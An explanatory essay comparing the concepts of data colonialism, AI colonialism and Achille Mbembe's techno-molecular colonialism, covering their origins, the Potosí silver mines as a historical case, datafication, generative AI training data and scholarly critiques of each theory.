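# AI colonialism, data colonialism and techno-molecular colonialism: how the three concepts overlap and differ

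## What do "colonialism" and "extraction" mean in this debate?

Critics of digital technology use the terms data colonialism, techno-molecular colonialism and AI colonialism to argue that colonialism has either never ended or has begun again in a new form. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholar Nick Couldry and the communication scholar Ulises Mejias use their term data colonialism to mean an emerging order that appropriates human life so that companies can continuously extract data from it for profit. Techno-molecular colonialism comes from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, who links it to the irreversible transformation of environments and the technological capture of life. AI colonialism has no single author, but those who use the phrase claim that the development and use of artificial intelligence continue or intensify colonial domination and extraction. Warmhold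 Mollema, who works on the philosophy of AI, brought the three concepts together in 2024.

All of these writers rely on the word "colonialism", and scholars disagreed about its meaning long before anyone applied it to phones or data centres.

### Colonialism

In the ordinary historical sense, colonialism is rule over a people by outsiders who dominate it, exploit its resources and labour, and impose their culture. Historians apply the word to settler colonies such as British North America, to territories such as British India that a foreign power administered without settling in large numbers, and to small maritime enclaves such as Hong Kong. *Colonialism and Postcolonialism* (2013), by the political philosopher Daniel Butt, reaches roughly the definition above by identifying features that recur in descriptions of colonialism, since a narrow definition would exclude peoples who describe their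 own experience as colonial and a very loose one would include every unequal dealing between two countries. For Butt, domination means that one people denies another self-determination and usually imposes rule from a separate political jurisdiction. Cultural imposition is the spread of the coloniser's religion, customs and language, whether out of belief in racial superiority, missionary zeal or a wish for control. Exploitation includes the slave trade, the taking of natural resources and cultural property, and the forcible introduction of capitalist production.

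Many people use "colonialism" and "imperialism" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Colonialism* traces "colony" to the Latin for farmer and "imperialism" to the Latin for command, which is why "colonialism" suggests settlers and "imperialism" suggests control from a distance. Lenin and later Marxists extended "imperialism" to cover a stage of capitalism, with or without foreign governors. Writers on technology also use the terms loosely. Renata Avila, for example, defines "digital colonialism" as the deployment of "imperial power" over vast numbers of people.

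Couldry and Mejias work with a different breakdown, and most of the later literature on data and AI borrows it. Historical colonialism, according to Couldry and Mejias, had four components:

1. the appropriation of resources;
2. unequal social relations that secure the appropriation;
3. an unequal distribution of the economic gains;
4. ideologies that justify the whole arrangement.

This list partly overlaps with Butt's account but omits foreign rule, which most people think of first. "Unequal social relations" would cover a governor and the governed, but also a landlord and a tenant. Couldry and Mejias leave out foreign rule because they set aside the detailed form of historical colonialism and look for its lasting function, which they take to be dispossession. The main dispute over the word is whether colonialism requires foreign rule.

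The silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit all four components and show how each supports the others. Spaniards began mining the mountain in 1545, about a dozen years after they overthrew the Inca state. The appropriation took place when the Spanish Crown claimed the ore beneath land it had conquered and granted miners the right to dig it.

In the 1570s the viceroy Francisco de Toledo turned the *mita*, an older Inca labour duty, into a colonial draft. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) dates the system from 1573 to 1812 and reports that it required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Refiners needed the mercury to separate silver from ore. Toledo's quota for Potosí was roughly 13,500 men a year. The draftees earned a wage, but less than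 hired workers did, so the unequal relation between Spaniard and Indian made much of the ore cheap enough to be worth mining.

The communities that supplied the men lost their labour at home, and the gains went to others. The Crown took a fifth of the silver as tax, and mine owners and merchants divided most of the rest. Ships carried a large part of the silver to Spain, and from there it passed to Spain's creditors and trading partners.

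Defenders of the Spanish conquest also justified it as a mission to convert the native peoples. They took native customs, from nakedness to an alleged unwillingness to work, as proof that these peoples could not recognise natural law and needed Spanish masters to civilise them. Dominican friars objected, pointing to Hispaniola, where Spanish rule had cut the indigenous population from 250,000 to 15,000 in two decades with little sign of religious instruction. The theologian Francisco de Vitoria denied that the pope could give away the Americas, but he allowed force where Indian communities obstructed peaceful travel and trade, which left the conquerors an argument they could use.

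### Coloniality

Spanish rule over Potosí ended in 1825, but its effects lasted. Dell compared districts on either side of the draft's old boundary in Peru and found that household consumption was about a quarter lower in those that had once sent men to the mines. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano described a legacy wider than this economic one. He used "coloniality" to mean the patterns of power, knowledge and racial ranking that outlast formal colonial rule. His essay *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, first published in Spanish in 1989, begins with the conquest of Latin America, which he sees as the origin of a world order that has concentrated the planet's resources in the hands of a small European minority.

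Quijano held that coloniality works through control of four areas of life. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, lists each with the institution that controls it: labour (capitalism), sex (the bourgeois family), authority (the nation-state) and intersubjectivity (Eurocentrism). Intersubjectivity concerns how people understand themselves and one another, and whose knowledge counts as knowledge. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, use a version that widens control of labour to control of the economy, including land and natural resources. In both versions race links the four areas, because colonisers presented racial categories as objective science and then used them to decide who did which work and who owned what.

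Muldoon and Wu use the decades after the Second World War as an example of coloniality without a colony. Western-led institutions such as the World Bank treated local knowledge and technology in poorer countries as backward and pressed Western ways of developing on them. Many of these countries were independent by then, but the colonial ranking of whose methods were modern remained.

The difference between colonialism and coloniality matters because "AI is colonial" can mean two things: that somebody is now using AI to dominate and dispossess a people, or that AI systems carry forward rankings that colonial rule set up, for instance by treating Western categories as universal. The second claim is much easier to support because it doesn't require a present-day coloniser. Mollema, however, sides with the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, for whom coloniality and colonialism "tend to refer to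 the same situation", on the ground that colonialism has continued without a break since the sixteenth century.

### Extraction

At Potosí, "extraction" meant mining silver from a mountain. Muldoon and Wu note that theories of extraction typically dealt with such cases, especially mines and plantations, before scholars extended them to digital business. In the extended sense, extraction means taking something of value, such as ore, labour or data, from people or places while most of the gain goes elsewhere.

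The idea of extraction extends fairly naturally to labour. Companies that build AI systems pay people to label images, write examples and judge a model's answers. Workers cannot get back the hours they spend on this, much as ore cannot be put back once it is mined. Muldoon and Wu describe a division of this work in which stable, well-paid jobs stay in Western technology hubs while precarious, low-paid ones go to poorer countries. The companies extract the difference between what the work is worth to them and what they pay for it.

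The term "extraction" is harder to apply to data. Business writers like to call data "the new oil", but critics who speak of data extraction reject the comparison. Couldry and Mejias, in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), object that oil lies in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, whereas data exist only when somebody has arranged social life to produce them. Their book gives the example of the novelist Sally Rooney, who kept fainting, was told by doctors to drink more, and turned to an app that reminds its users to drink and tracks how much they have had. Her thirst had left no record until the app gave her a new habit, which produced the data. A single entry is worth almost nothing until a company can combine it with her other entries and other people's.

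So "extracting data" involves making the data before taking it. Couldry and Mejias reply that this is less peculiar than it sounds, because nature also had to be reorganised before anyone could treat it as "raw material". By "raw" they mean available for exploitation without resistance, and the mountain at Potosí became raw in that sense only through conquest and a labour draft. This is a good reply, but one difference remains. Mining removed the silver from Potosí, but logging a glass of water does not take the water from the person who drank it. If data extraction takes something away, the loss must be of another kind, which Couldry and Mejias locate in continuous monitoring and the erosion of personal autonomy. The word "extraction" does not show which kind of loss a writer means, so it is worth checking each time.

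### Datafication, digital capitalism and the Global South

Datafication is the turning of activities, bodies and environments into digital data. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier introduced the word in a 2013 book on big data, where they distinguished it from digitisation. Photographing a printed page digitises it, but datafying it also requires software to convert the image into text that a computer can index and search. Mejias and Couldry's *Datafication* (2019) adds a second element, the generation of value from the data, which is most often profit but can also be state control or civic benefit. In their sense, a shopping list on paper is not data, but the same list typed into Google's note-taking app is, particularly once algorithms compare it with other people's lists.

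Almost anything can be datafied. Mejias and Couldry mention sunshine and rainfall as well as heartbeats, and businesses were tracking goods through supply chains long before social media companies tracked friendships. But Mejias and Couldry's essay deals only with data about human life. This is one reason their account of colonialism differs from Mbembe's, which also covers soil and ecosystems.

Digital capitalism is the part of the capitalist economy organised around data, platforms and computing. Mollema includes in it cloud services and data centres, the energy those centres consume, and the mining of raw materials for their hardware. The argument that data extraction and mining belong together relies heavily on the breadth of this list. Mollema grants that digital capitalism is not a separate system, but keeps the word "digital" to draw attention to what AI adds. Couldry and Mejias are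 warier of labels because they think data colonialism is preparing a new stage of capitalism that is still too new to name reliably.

The Global South is a political term that only partly follows the map. It covers the countries and peoples, mostly once colonised, that hold less power in the world economy, which in practice means much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some authors, such as Mollema, also place oppressed and marginalised groups inside rich countries in the South, and the ruling elites of poorer countries in the North. Under that definition, figures for trade or profit between countries cannot by themselves show whether AI takes from the South, because a single country can contain parts of both. Muldoon and Wu prefer "majority world", a phrase from the Bangladeshi photojournalist Shahidul Alam, which reminds readers that most of humanity lives there.

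### How the three terms appeared

All three terms have precursors. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) trace the link between computing and colonialism back to 2010, when Lilly Irani, Paul Dourish and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing" at a conference on human-computer interaction. The phrase "digital colonialism" was in print by 2013. Jim Thatcher and colleagues proposed "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016.

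Couldry and Mejias had started their own work in January of that year. They first presented it at a conference in Colombia in July 2017, then set it out in the article *Data colonialism* (2018) and in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They gave "data colonialism" the meaning it now usually has, and they insist that it is not a metaphor. They have continued to widen its use, and *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies it to developments in the American government.

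Mbembe's "techno-molecular colonialism" dates from 2020. That year, other writers applied colonial language directly to AI. Abeba Birhane wrote of the "algorithmic colonisation" of Africa, and Shakir Mohamed, a scientist at Google DeepMind, examined with two colleagues what they called "algorithmic coloniality", the way algorithms reproduce colonial power structures. "AI colonialism" came into wide use from about 2022, when the journalist Karen Hao led a series under that title for *MIT Technology Review*. Mollema's paper, from February 2024, groups Mbembe's term with digital capitalism's drive to extract both data and natural resources under the heading of AI colonialism, citing "the colonial characteristics they share".

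## What does data colonialism claim?

Couldry and Mejias define data colonialism as "an emerging order for the appropriation of human life". In their account, companies carry out this appropriation through data. A record of someone's shopping, driving or sleep gives a company some control over activities that used to lie outside the market. Their 2018 article has been cited over 2,000 times, according to *Digital Bandung* in The Ideas Letter. Mejias and Couldry's *Data Grab* (2024) presents the theory to a more general audience.

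### How life becomes data

The theory starts from the premise that data, unlike oil, do not exist until somebody has arranged people's lives to produce them. Couldry and Mejias object to the comparison with oil because it hides this arrangement. People who accept the comparison will argue about who should own the data or how to refine them, and are unlikely to ask whether companies should collect them at all.

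Google tried another comparison in January 2019. One day after a fine of $57 million over its privacy practices, as Couldry and Mejias report, the company announced that data were "more like sunlight than oil". Sunlight never runs out and has no owner, so nobody can steal it. But the sun also shines without anyone's help, and the comparison therefore has the same fault. (The blurb of *Data Grab* calls data "the new oil" all the same, which contradicts its authors' argument.)

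People accept this arrangement because of what Couldry and Mejias call data relations, the relations between people and institutions that make data available for extraction. The idea is modelled on labour relations. Most people in a capitalist economy take it for granted that they will work for a wage, and Couldry and Mejias expect handing over data to become just as ordinary, until it forms a second foundation of the social order alongside wage labour. *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities* (Couldry and Mejias, 2024) gives the examples of a worker whose employer tracks and scores every movement and a child whose school platform stores every mistake. Neither can easily refuse without leaving the job or the class.

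Couldry also gives a theoretical basis for the comparison with labour in Alves and Morato's *Interview with Nick Couldry*. Marx thought that labour could become a commodity only through abstraction, when buyers and sellers turn very different kinds of work into priced units of a set length. Datafication is also a form of abstraction, but it extends to people who are not at work.

Companies appropriate the data in what Couldry and Mejias now call data territories. These are digital spaces, such as social media platforms, where the owner automatically captures whatever people do and has exclusive control of the record. The owners belong to a "social quantification sector" that includes makers of phones and smart fridges, builders of platforms such as Facebook and WeChat, brokers such as Acxiom that repackage and sell data, and businesses such as Uber and Netflix that could not run without them.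 Most of the data's value comes from combining one person's records with other people's. Couldry and Mejias told the LSE Review of Books in May 2024 that much of this data is worth more to the company that collected it than on the market, and that even data a company cannot yet sell may attract investors.

As companies make more money from data, they also gain more power over people. A company compares a person with many others to build a profile, or "data double", and then treats the person according to it. An insurer could in principle raise a woman's premium because of patterns in strangers' fitness records. Laws that protect data about a named individual don't cover much of this. Couldry and Mejias therefore oppose schemes to pay people for their data, since the collection would continue.

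Couldry and Mejias also think that a user's consent is irrelevant, because continuous monitoring damages the "space of the self", the minimum of integrity that someone needs to be a self. This is the weakest part of their argument. Their 2019 article supports the claim with Hegel and the Latin American philosopher Enrique Dussel rather than with studies of people under monitoring, and someone who wears a fitness tracker all day does not obviously lack a self.

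### A location app

Suppose a commuter installs a free map app. She accepts the terms, and her phone begins to report where she is. *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession* (Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi, 2016) reproduces the screen on which new Google Maps users had to accept the company's terms of service and privacy policy. Each of the four components that Couldry and Mejias find in historical colonialism has a counterpart in the commuter's case.

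A company appropriates a user's movements by recording them. Thatcher and colleagues point out that a single location is worth almost nothing until an algorithm links it with her earlier locations, with other users and with patterns of activity in the places they move through. After a few weeks, the record shows where she sleeps and works, and which clinic she visits.

A company appropriates a user's data under a contract that she did not write, has probably not read and cannot negotiate. Thatcher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says that people click "yes" because the only alternative is to boycott the company. The company can also compare her with millions of other users and classify her in ways she cannot see.

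In return she gets directions and traffic warnings based on data from other people's phones. The company gets an asset that helps it sell advertising for as long as she carries the phone. Other companies sell such data directly. Thatcher and colleagues cite a 2015 report that put mobile carriers' data sales at roughly $24 billion a year.

The ideology that justifies data colonialism appears in words such as "convenience" and "personalisation". Couldry and Mejias see a larger belief behind these words, that people can truly know the world only by collecting as much data as possible. European colonisers similarly claimed that their own reason was superior.

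The division of gains is the hardest part of the colonial comparison to apply to data. The labour draft for the Potosí mines left villages worse off, but it is far from clear that a commuter would be better off without a mapping app. Couldry and Mejias argue that people are used to judging each deal with a service separately and so miss the larger pattern, in which a few companies gain control over a whole society's data. That may be right, but many one-sided contracts have all four features, so the case for the word "colonial" depends on their claims about scale and history.

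### A new colonialism and a new capitalism

Couldry and Mejias claim that people's relations with data are becoming colonial, because companies now appropriate life in a form and on a scale comparable to historical colonialism. They also claim that capitalism drives this process and is entering a new stage.

To support the claim about scale, they point beyond social media to warehouses, workplaces, transport and farming. They quote IBM's promise that internet-connected devices can "liquify whole industries", much as financial markets make it easy to trade currencies. They see only one precedent for such an expansion of what business can exploit, the start of European colonialism in the late fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries.

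Couldry and Mejias rely on the German jurist Carl Schmitt for their argument about form, although he was nostalgic for Europe's colonial order. Schmitt admitted that the conquest of the Americas was not legal in any ordinary sense. In his account, the conquerors broke one order and made another by occupying the land, and their scientific surveys gave them a better title to it than the inhabitants had. Couldry and Mejias see a parallel in the way companies collected data first and then justified it by claiming that Big Data would bring superior knowledge. European lawmakers responded with the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and regulated consent and purposes but left continuous data collection in place.

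The parallel works for the order of events but is weaker on sovereignty, because conquerors replaced the authorities they found, whereas Google operates under governments that can fine it.

Couldry and Mejias think data colonialism shares a function with the old colonialism, which is to take resources on a vast scale and make the taking look natural. They do not expect the old colonialism to repeat itself in detail, and they reject any equation with slavery. Data colonialism relies less on physical violence, and it has two centres of power, the United States and China.

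They base their claim about capitalism on precedent, citing the historian Eric Williams, who wrote that by 1750 hardly any trading or manufacturing town in England lacked a connection with colonial trade, and that the profits helped to finance the Industrial Revolution. They argue that data colonialism is now laying the ground for another stage of capitalism, in which human life itself becomes an input to production. They compare this with Marx's account of seed and manure, which were simply part of people's dealings with the land before they became factors of capitalist production.

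Nobody can check this forecast yet, and a single precedent is weak evidence for it. Couldry and Mejias acknowledge a difference that somewhat weakens their case. Spain seized the Americas long before industrial capitalism existed, while today's companies collect data inside a centuries-old capitalist economy. A sceptic can ask what colonial history adds to the explanation if capitalism already gives companies a motive to collect data.

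### Surveillance capitalism and dispossession

The best-known account of data extraction that doesn't rely on colonialism is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff describes how companies, especially Google, claim human experience as free raw material and use it to predict and steer behaviour. She mentions colonial conquest, but Couldry and Mejias object that she uses it only as a striking parallel. On their reading, she treats surveillance capitalism as a recent and deviant form of American capitalism that reform could correct. They see no healthy earlier state to return to, because capitalism grew out of colonial appropriation. In their view, regulating a few rogue companies would therefore not change the wider practice of data collection.

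By 2025, Couldry and Mejias were arguing that surveillance capitalism could not explain events in Washington. Early that year, Elon Musk's team in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gained access to sensitive federal data. They argued that the aim was to put data about citizens into the hands of companies and of officials acting outside the law, which went beyond earning money from tracking. They compared Musk's alliance with President Trump to the alliances that Hernán Cortés and the British East India Company formed with their own states.

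This example fits awkwardly with a definition of data colonialism as companies extracting data for profit. Couldry had already broadened that definition in his introduction to *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), by Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, to include cases where governments seize data for control. The broader definition covers more cases, but it makes it harder to say which large-scale data collection would not count as data colonialism.

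In their earlier account of data colonialism, Thatcher and colleagues start from capitalism, building on the geographer David Harvey. Marx described a "primitive accumulation" that came before capitalism proper and left workers with nothing to sell but their labour. Harvey argued that this kind of taking never stopped. When investors have more capital than they can use profitably, they look for assets they can get very cheaply, a process he called accumulation by dispossession. His examples include intellectual property rights over the genetic material of whole populations.

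Thatcher and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to daily life. Phones and apps first make private moments, such as a meal or a date, measurable. A licence agreement then gives the company control of the record. The company separates the record from the person, combines it with many others and sells predictions about a type of consumer. Companies can therefore invest surplus capital without new territory, by reaching further into the lives of existing customers.

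E-International Relations' *Between Knowledge and Value* uses the political theorist Robert Nichols's account of dispossession to explain how people can lose data that did not exist until an app recorded it. Nichols argues that dispossession can turn something into property in the same act that transfers it. For example, a commuter never owned a record of her journeys, but the process that made the record also gave it to somebody else.

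Thatcher and colleagues use colonialism as a metaphor to replace an earlier one, in which enthusiasts described the internet as a frontier for bold pioneers to settle. In the colonial metaphor, users are the people whose land the pioneers settled. *Theorising Digital Dispossession* keeps the idea of dispossession but finds the colonial metaphors inadequate, and proposes "accumulation by digital dispossession" instead.

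Couldry and Mejias, who insist that data colonialism is literally colonialism, object that treating it as a metaphor leaves capitalism as the only real explanation. Harvey's theory can explain how the commuter lost control of her record without any reference to the sixteenth century. The colonial history explains why companies feel entitled to the record and why the harm so often follows old racial lines.

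### Who is colonised?

Data colonialism claims that almost anyone can be colonised, because companies can extract data wherever people live. Couldry and Mejias told the LSE Review of Books that exploitation "happens everywhere and all the time", even when people are relaxing with friends, but that the traditional victims of colonialism feel it most. Some users even benefit, because they never see certain violent videos that a low-paid worker in the Philippines has watched and flagged.

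In one of their examples, old and new colonialism affect the same people. Idle No More, a movement of indigenous peoples in Canada, used social media to defend ancestral resources. Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, a Nishnaabeg scholar and writer, later reflected that every tweet and photo the movement posted had made money for the world's largest corporations, and so had helped "to reinforce the system of settler colonialism".

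Critics reply that the theory obscures such differences. If a commuter in London and a content moderator in Manila are both colonised, the word no longer distinguishes their situations. *Between Knowledge and Value* objects that colonialism cannot be reduced to a single act of appropriation and separated from its time and place. Colonies were also testing grounds for techniques of government, and the essay compares this to current experiments with biometric identification on refugees and other displaced people.

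María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord object on more practical grounds. They argue that Latin America's digital infrastructure is less developed, so datafication cannot unfold there as it did in Europe and North America.

Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré also warn against "data universalism", the habit of discussing Big Data as though it worked the same way in every society. They accept the idea of data colonialism, but others have used their warning to criticise it. Stefano Calzati, for instance, treats the sweeping theory as itself a colonising move. In the title of a commentary, Densua Mumford calls data colonialism "compelling and useful" but asks "whither epistemes?", meaning what becomes of different peoples' ways of knowing.

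Couldry and Mejias answer these critics in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*. In response to the charge of universalism, they agree that it would be a mistake to assume datafication plays out identically everywhere. They say they only observe that companies and governments almost everywhere promote the same vision of Big Data, and describe that vision in order to oppose it. They also place knowledge near the centre of their theory, because they follow Quijano in holding that colonialism centrally involves presenting one group's outlook as universal reason.

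They reply to Segura and Waisbord that infrastructure can change fast. China reached intense datafication in less than half a century. American companies are also expanding internet access in poorer countries, for example through Free Basics, Facebook's free but limited internet service.

Couldry and Mejias hold that data extraction can happen in rich countries as well as former colonies, but is "particularly malign where it overlaps with historic colonialism's legacy". Mirca Madianou's narrower theory of "technocolonialism" describes how digital tools in humanitarian aid reproduce colonial relations in the Global South. Couldry and Mejias ask how that theory accounts for poor people in the United States, since agencies extract data from them too. They also think data extraction may create new rankings of people on top of the racial ones it inherits.

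The reply to the charge of universalism is convincing, but the reply about flattening is less so. If people in former colonies suffer more because earlier colonialism left them exposed, earlier colonialism explains the difference, and data extraction explains only what they share with everybody else. On knowledge, Couldry and Mejias say that indigenous and marginalised peoples must help define the struggle, but this is a demand about who takes part and does not yet show how other ways of knowing would change the theory.

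### Generative AI

Since 2024 Couldry and Mejias have applied the theory to AI systems that produce text and images. Novelists, artists and newspapers were then suing AI companies for training models on their work without permission. In the Truthout article *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them*, Couldry and Mejias argued that the copyright cases left out the emails, photos and videos that ordinary people had uploaded. They compared the companies' attitude with *terra nullius*, or "no one's land", the doctrine under which Britain claimed Australia although people had lived there for millennia. In their LSE article they called coloniality the clearest explanation for the "sheer audacity" of companies that treat everything humanity has produced as "fodder" for their models.

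The attitude that Couldry and Mejias describe, that a resource is there for the taking, is easy to recognise in how companies collect training data. Their claim that companies must first reorganise life to obtain data fits novels and paintings less well, because these existed before any company arranged for people to produce them. In this respect they resemble oil more than the commuter's location record does. The claim applies better to what people do on platforms, including their conversations with AI systems.

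Couldry took up those conversations in a keynote lecture in October 2025. According to the notes in Bruns (2025), *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people who use an AI system to ask questions, develop ideas and revise their goals are also supplying it with training data. He described this as the corporate capture of the human mind, and he expected personal assistants trained on all of a person's data to take it further. He is writing a book on the subject, *Corporatizing the Mind*.

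Bruns also records Couldry as saying that everyday users willingly support this change. A year earlier, Couldry and Mejias had told the LSE Review of Books that force, rather than choice, underlies the new order. Couldry's answer to Alves and Morato suggests a possible way to reconcile the two statements. He said that force often works without violence, through norms such as "you won't have a job unless you accept this". That explanation fits an office worker whose employer requires an AI tool, but it is less persuasive for someone who opens a chatbot at home to plan a holiday.

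### Minerals, energy and land

In the theory, natural resources are mainly what earlier colonisers took. Couldry and Mejias write that the new order appropriates human life as data "instead of natural resources and labor", and their Truthout article draws the same contrast. But they think the older kind of taking continues. They say that capitalism still exploits labour and transforms physical nature while adding data to its inputs, and that the new colonialism adds a new toolkit to the old one.

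In one sentence of the preface to *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias go further and write that data colonialism takes physical resources as well as people's means of understanding the world. This is hard to reconcile with "instead of", and they do not explain in the preface which physical resources they mean.

Couldry and Mejias discuss energy use and environmental damage as harms, or as causes that might unite people. They helped to found the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, whose principles mention the heavy damage that extractive technologies do to the physical environment, and their 2025 essay lists sustainability and energy use among issues that cross borders. But their account of data relations and both of their main claims would not change if we ignored the copper in the commuter's phone and the electricity behind the map.

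Couldry tells Alves and Morato that the data grab turns "natural systems too" into inputs to capital. In context, this most naturally means that companies collect data about nature as well as about people, for example from sensors in a field. The remark does not extend to the mine that supplied the sensors' metal.

*Resisting Data Colonialism*, written by members and allies of the Tierra Común network, has a wider scope. Its stories of resistance include campaigns against mining in Acacoyagua, in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and against a Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile. In the same book, Alejandro Mayoral Baños argues that natural resources became a less dependable source of profit late in the twentieth century, as the climate changed and supplies proved finite, and that businesses turned to data as a new source of revenue. On this account, data partly replace minerals, whereas Mollema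 proposes that companies extract both at once as parts of a single system.

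## What does Mbembe mean by techno-molecular colonialism?

Mollema could connect data to natural resources partly because Mbembe was already writing about digital technology, polluted air and exhausted land as a single crisis. Mbembe, a historian and political philosopher who teaches in Johannesburg, first became known for his work on power and violence in African states after independence. In a trilogy of books that began in 2016, he turned to technology and the future of life on Earth, and "techno-molecular colonialism" belongs to this later work. He introduced the term in the second half of a sentence, whereas Couldry and Mejias defined data colonialism and matched it to four components of historical colonialism.

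### One sentence in 2020

Mbembe (2020) uses the term "techno-molecular colonialism" once, near the end of *Meditation on the Second Creation*, an essay of about three pages published in the art journal *e-flux* in December 2020. He calls the "viral age" the corollary of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity has become a dominant force on the planet. He then mentions irreversible changes to environments and the expansion of a new kind of colonialism, which he calls techno-molecular.

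Grammatically, these phrases could name further causes of the viral age, or they could explain what the Anthropocene consists of. On the second reading, the new colonialism is part of the planetary change. Either way, the viral age follows from techno-molecular colonialism, which must already exist if it is expanding. The sentence does not identify the colonisers, the people they rule or the things they take.

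The lines around the sentence clarify the term a little. Just before it, Mbembe writes that many peoples, above all in Africa, have known catastrophe as a never-ending process. Just after it, he predicts that the air will fill with more dust, toxic gas and waste, and that attention will return to the organs most exposed to suffocation. So his immediate subject is the physical environment and the bodies that breathe its air. He doesn't mention data in that sentence, and he mentions artificial intelligence in the essay only in a list of technologies. Mollema adds the emphasis on AI when explaining the term as "new forms of colonization revolving around AI".

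### From the essay to the book

Mbembe's book on the subject exists in two versions. In October 2021 *e-flux* published an excerpt, *The Earthly Community* (Mbembe, 2021), and announced that the book was forthcoming in French. However, an English version with the same title came out first, in 2022, translated by Steven Corcoran for a Rotterdam publisher. The French version, *La communauté terrestre*, followed in 2023. Oliver Coates, who reviewed both in *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism* (Coates, 2025), found that they share a good deal of material but differ in structure, in some of their text and in some chapter titles. The English version has 144 pages and the French 259. Mollema cites page 32 of the English version for the term, and the passage may be in a different place in the French version or missing from it.

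The French version discusses the idea at greater length. Its German translation, Mbembe's *Die terrestrische Gemeinschaft* (2025), has a section of about five pages titled "Technisch-molekularer Kolonialismus". It is in the fourth chapter, between sections on capital as a magnetic field and on the dialectic of interlocking and separation. The third chapter has the same title as the essay, "The Second Creation". In the preface, Mbembe says that he reused parts of earlier texts, sometimes word for word.

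The order of these headings suggests that by 2023 Mbembe was explaining the new colonialism through capital's power to attract things as well as through environmental damage. Mollema, drawing on the English version, gives second-hand support for this reading by describing a "techno-colonial market" with a magnetic power that treats everything as raw material. The 2020 essay gives little sign that a market would be so central.

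### Mendes and the patented gene

Margarida Mendes, a Portuguese curator and researcher, used the phrase "molecular colonialism" before Mbembe used his term. It is the title of her essay about the German drug and chemical company Bayer and its purchase of Monsanto, the American seed and herbicide company. Mbembe named the essay in *Thoughts on the planetary* (Nilsen, 2019), an interview with the Norwegian journalist Torbjørn Tumyr Nilsen. Nilsen recorded the interview in November 2018, and Mbembe substantially amended the transcript before it appeared in English in September 2019, at least fifteen months before his own term. He does not mention Mendes in the *Meditation*. But Coates notes that the footnotes in Mbembe's books do not record everything he draws on, and Mendes's essay is the most likely source of "molecular".

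According to the extracts in Zoethical's *Molecular Colonialism*, Mendes first describes the business logic of the merger, which allowed one company to sell both products that contaminate food and bodies and the remedies. She then argues that when a company patents a genetic alteration to a plant and sells the seed, people who eat the crop absorb the patented genes "in a proprietary relationship of biological subjugation". In her view, their bodies become corporate territory, which they carry across different legal systems as they travel.

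Taken literally, this is wrong. Digestion breaks down most of the DNA in food, and eating a patented soybean gives no company a legal claim on the person who ate it. Patents do bind farmers, however. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had grown soybeans containing Monsanto's patented trait and replanted seed saved from the harvest. He owned the beans but could not lawfully use them to grow more. A company that controls one gene can therefore restrict what a farmer does with a field, which is a stronger case for "molecular colonialism" than the eating of patented food.

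Companies and governments increasingly manage life with algorithms. Mendes argues that in doing so they misunderstand nature, which she describes as an open system that no model can fully compute. She cites the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, who has shown with a colleague that any large enough database must contain regular patterns, whatever its data are about, so most of the correlations in it are spurious. This is a good reason to distrust a correlation found by searching a huge database, but it doesn't show that living things are unpredictable, because researchers can test a pattern on new data and discard it if it fails. The program AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins from their genetic sequences, often very accurately. Mendes's argument is stronger for whole organisms and ecosystems, which are much harder to model.

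Mbembe took up the argument about computation but not the part about patents. In his conversation with Nilsen, he credits Mendes with showing how widely people believe that everything can be computed and predicted. He objects that life is an open system, "nonlinear and exponentially chaotic". He also worries that the alliance between big data and genetic research encourages people to treat life as a computable object. He adds that he isn't against mathematics or computation and only denies that they are enough to explain life.

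### Air, soil, cells and neurons

Mbembe uses "molecular" in more than one sense. In the same interview, he describes Israel's blockade of Gaza as "molecular strangulation", meaning that the authorities adjust who and what may enter or leave without sealing the territory completely. Molecular control in this sense is very fine control, which need not involve actual molecules. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari similarly used "molecular" for small, shifting processes, in contrast to the large fixed units of states and classes. Deleuze was among Mbembe's early influences.

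In the *Meditation*, "molecular" fits the particles that people inhale and the virus then spreading. In *Africa* (Confavreux, 2020), an interview with the French online journal Mediapart, Mbembe says that capital wants to extend its grip beyond the ocean floor and the stars to "atoms, cells and neurons". The word therefore adds a change of scale to the older picture of colonialism, in which a government ruled a territory and its people. The powers Mbembe has in mind act on things inside a person, such as a lung or a nerve cell, and on things that pass between people and their surroundings, such as air.

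Mbembe discusses soil and air most fully in *The Weight of Life* (2020), which appeared two months before the *Meditation*. He lists ultrafine dust, nitrate pollution, agrochemicals, shrinking fish stocks and damaged mangrove swamps, and blames a system that extracts and wastes the Earth's resources. He also argues that industrial meat production, single-crop farming, closer contact between humans and other species, and climate change make new pandemics more likely. This explains how he could call the viral age a corollary of environmental change. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 itself came from, but his reasoning is familiar from ecology and does not require the idea of colonialism.

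The science in this essay is not always reliable. Mbembe writes that the atmosphere will soon contain more carbon dioxide than oxygen. Oxygen makes up about 21 per cent of the air and carbon dioxide about 0.04 per cent. The mistake doesn't affect what he says about dust or fish, but it is a reason to read his late essays as philosophy and not to rely on them for scientific facts.

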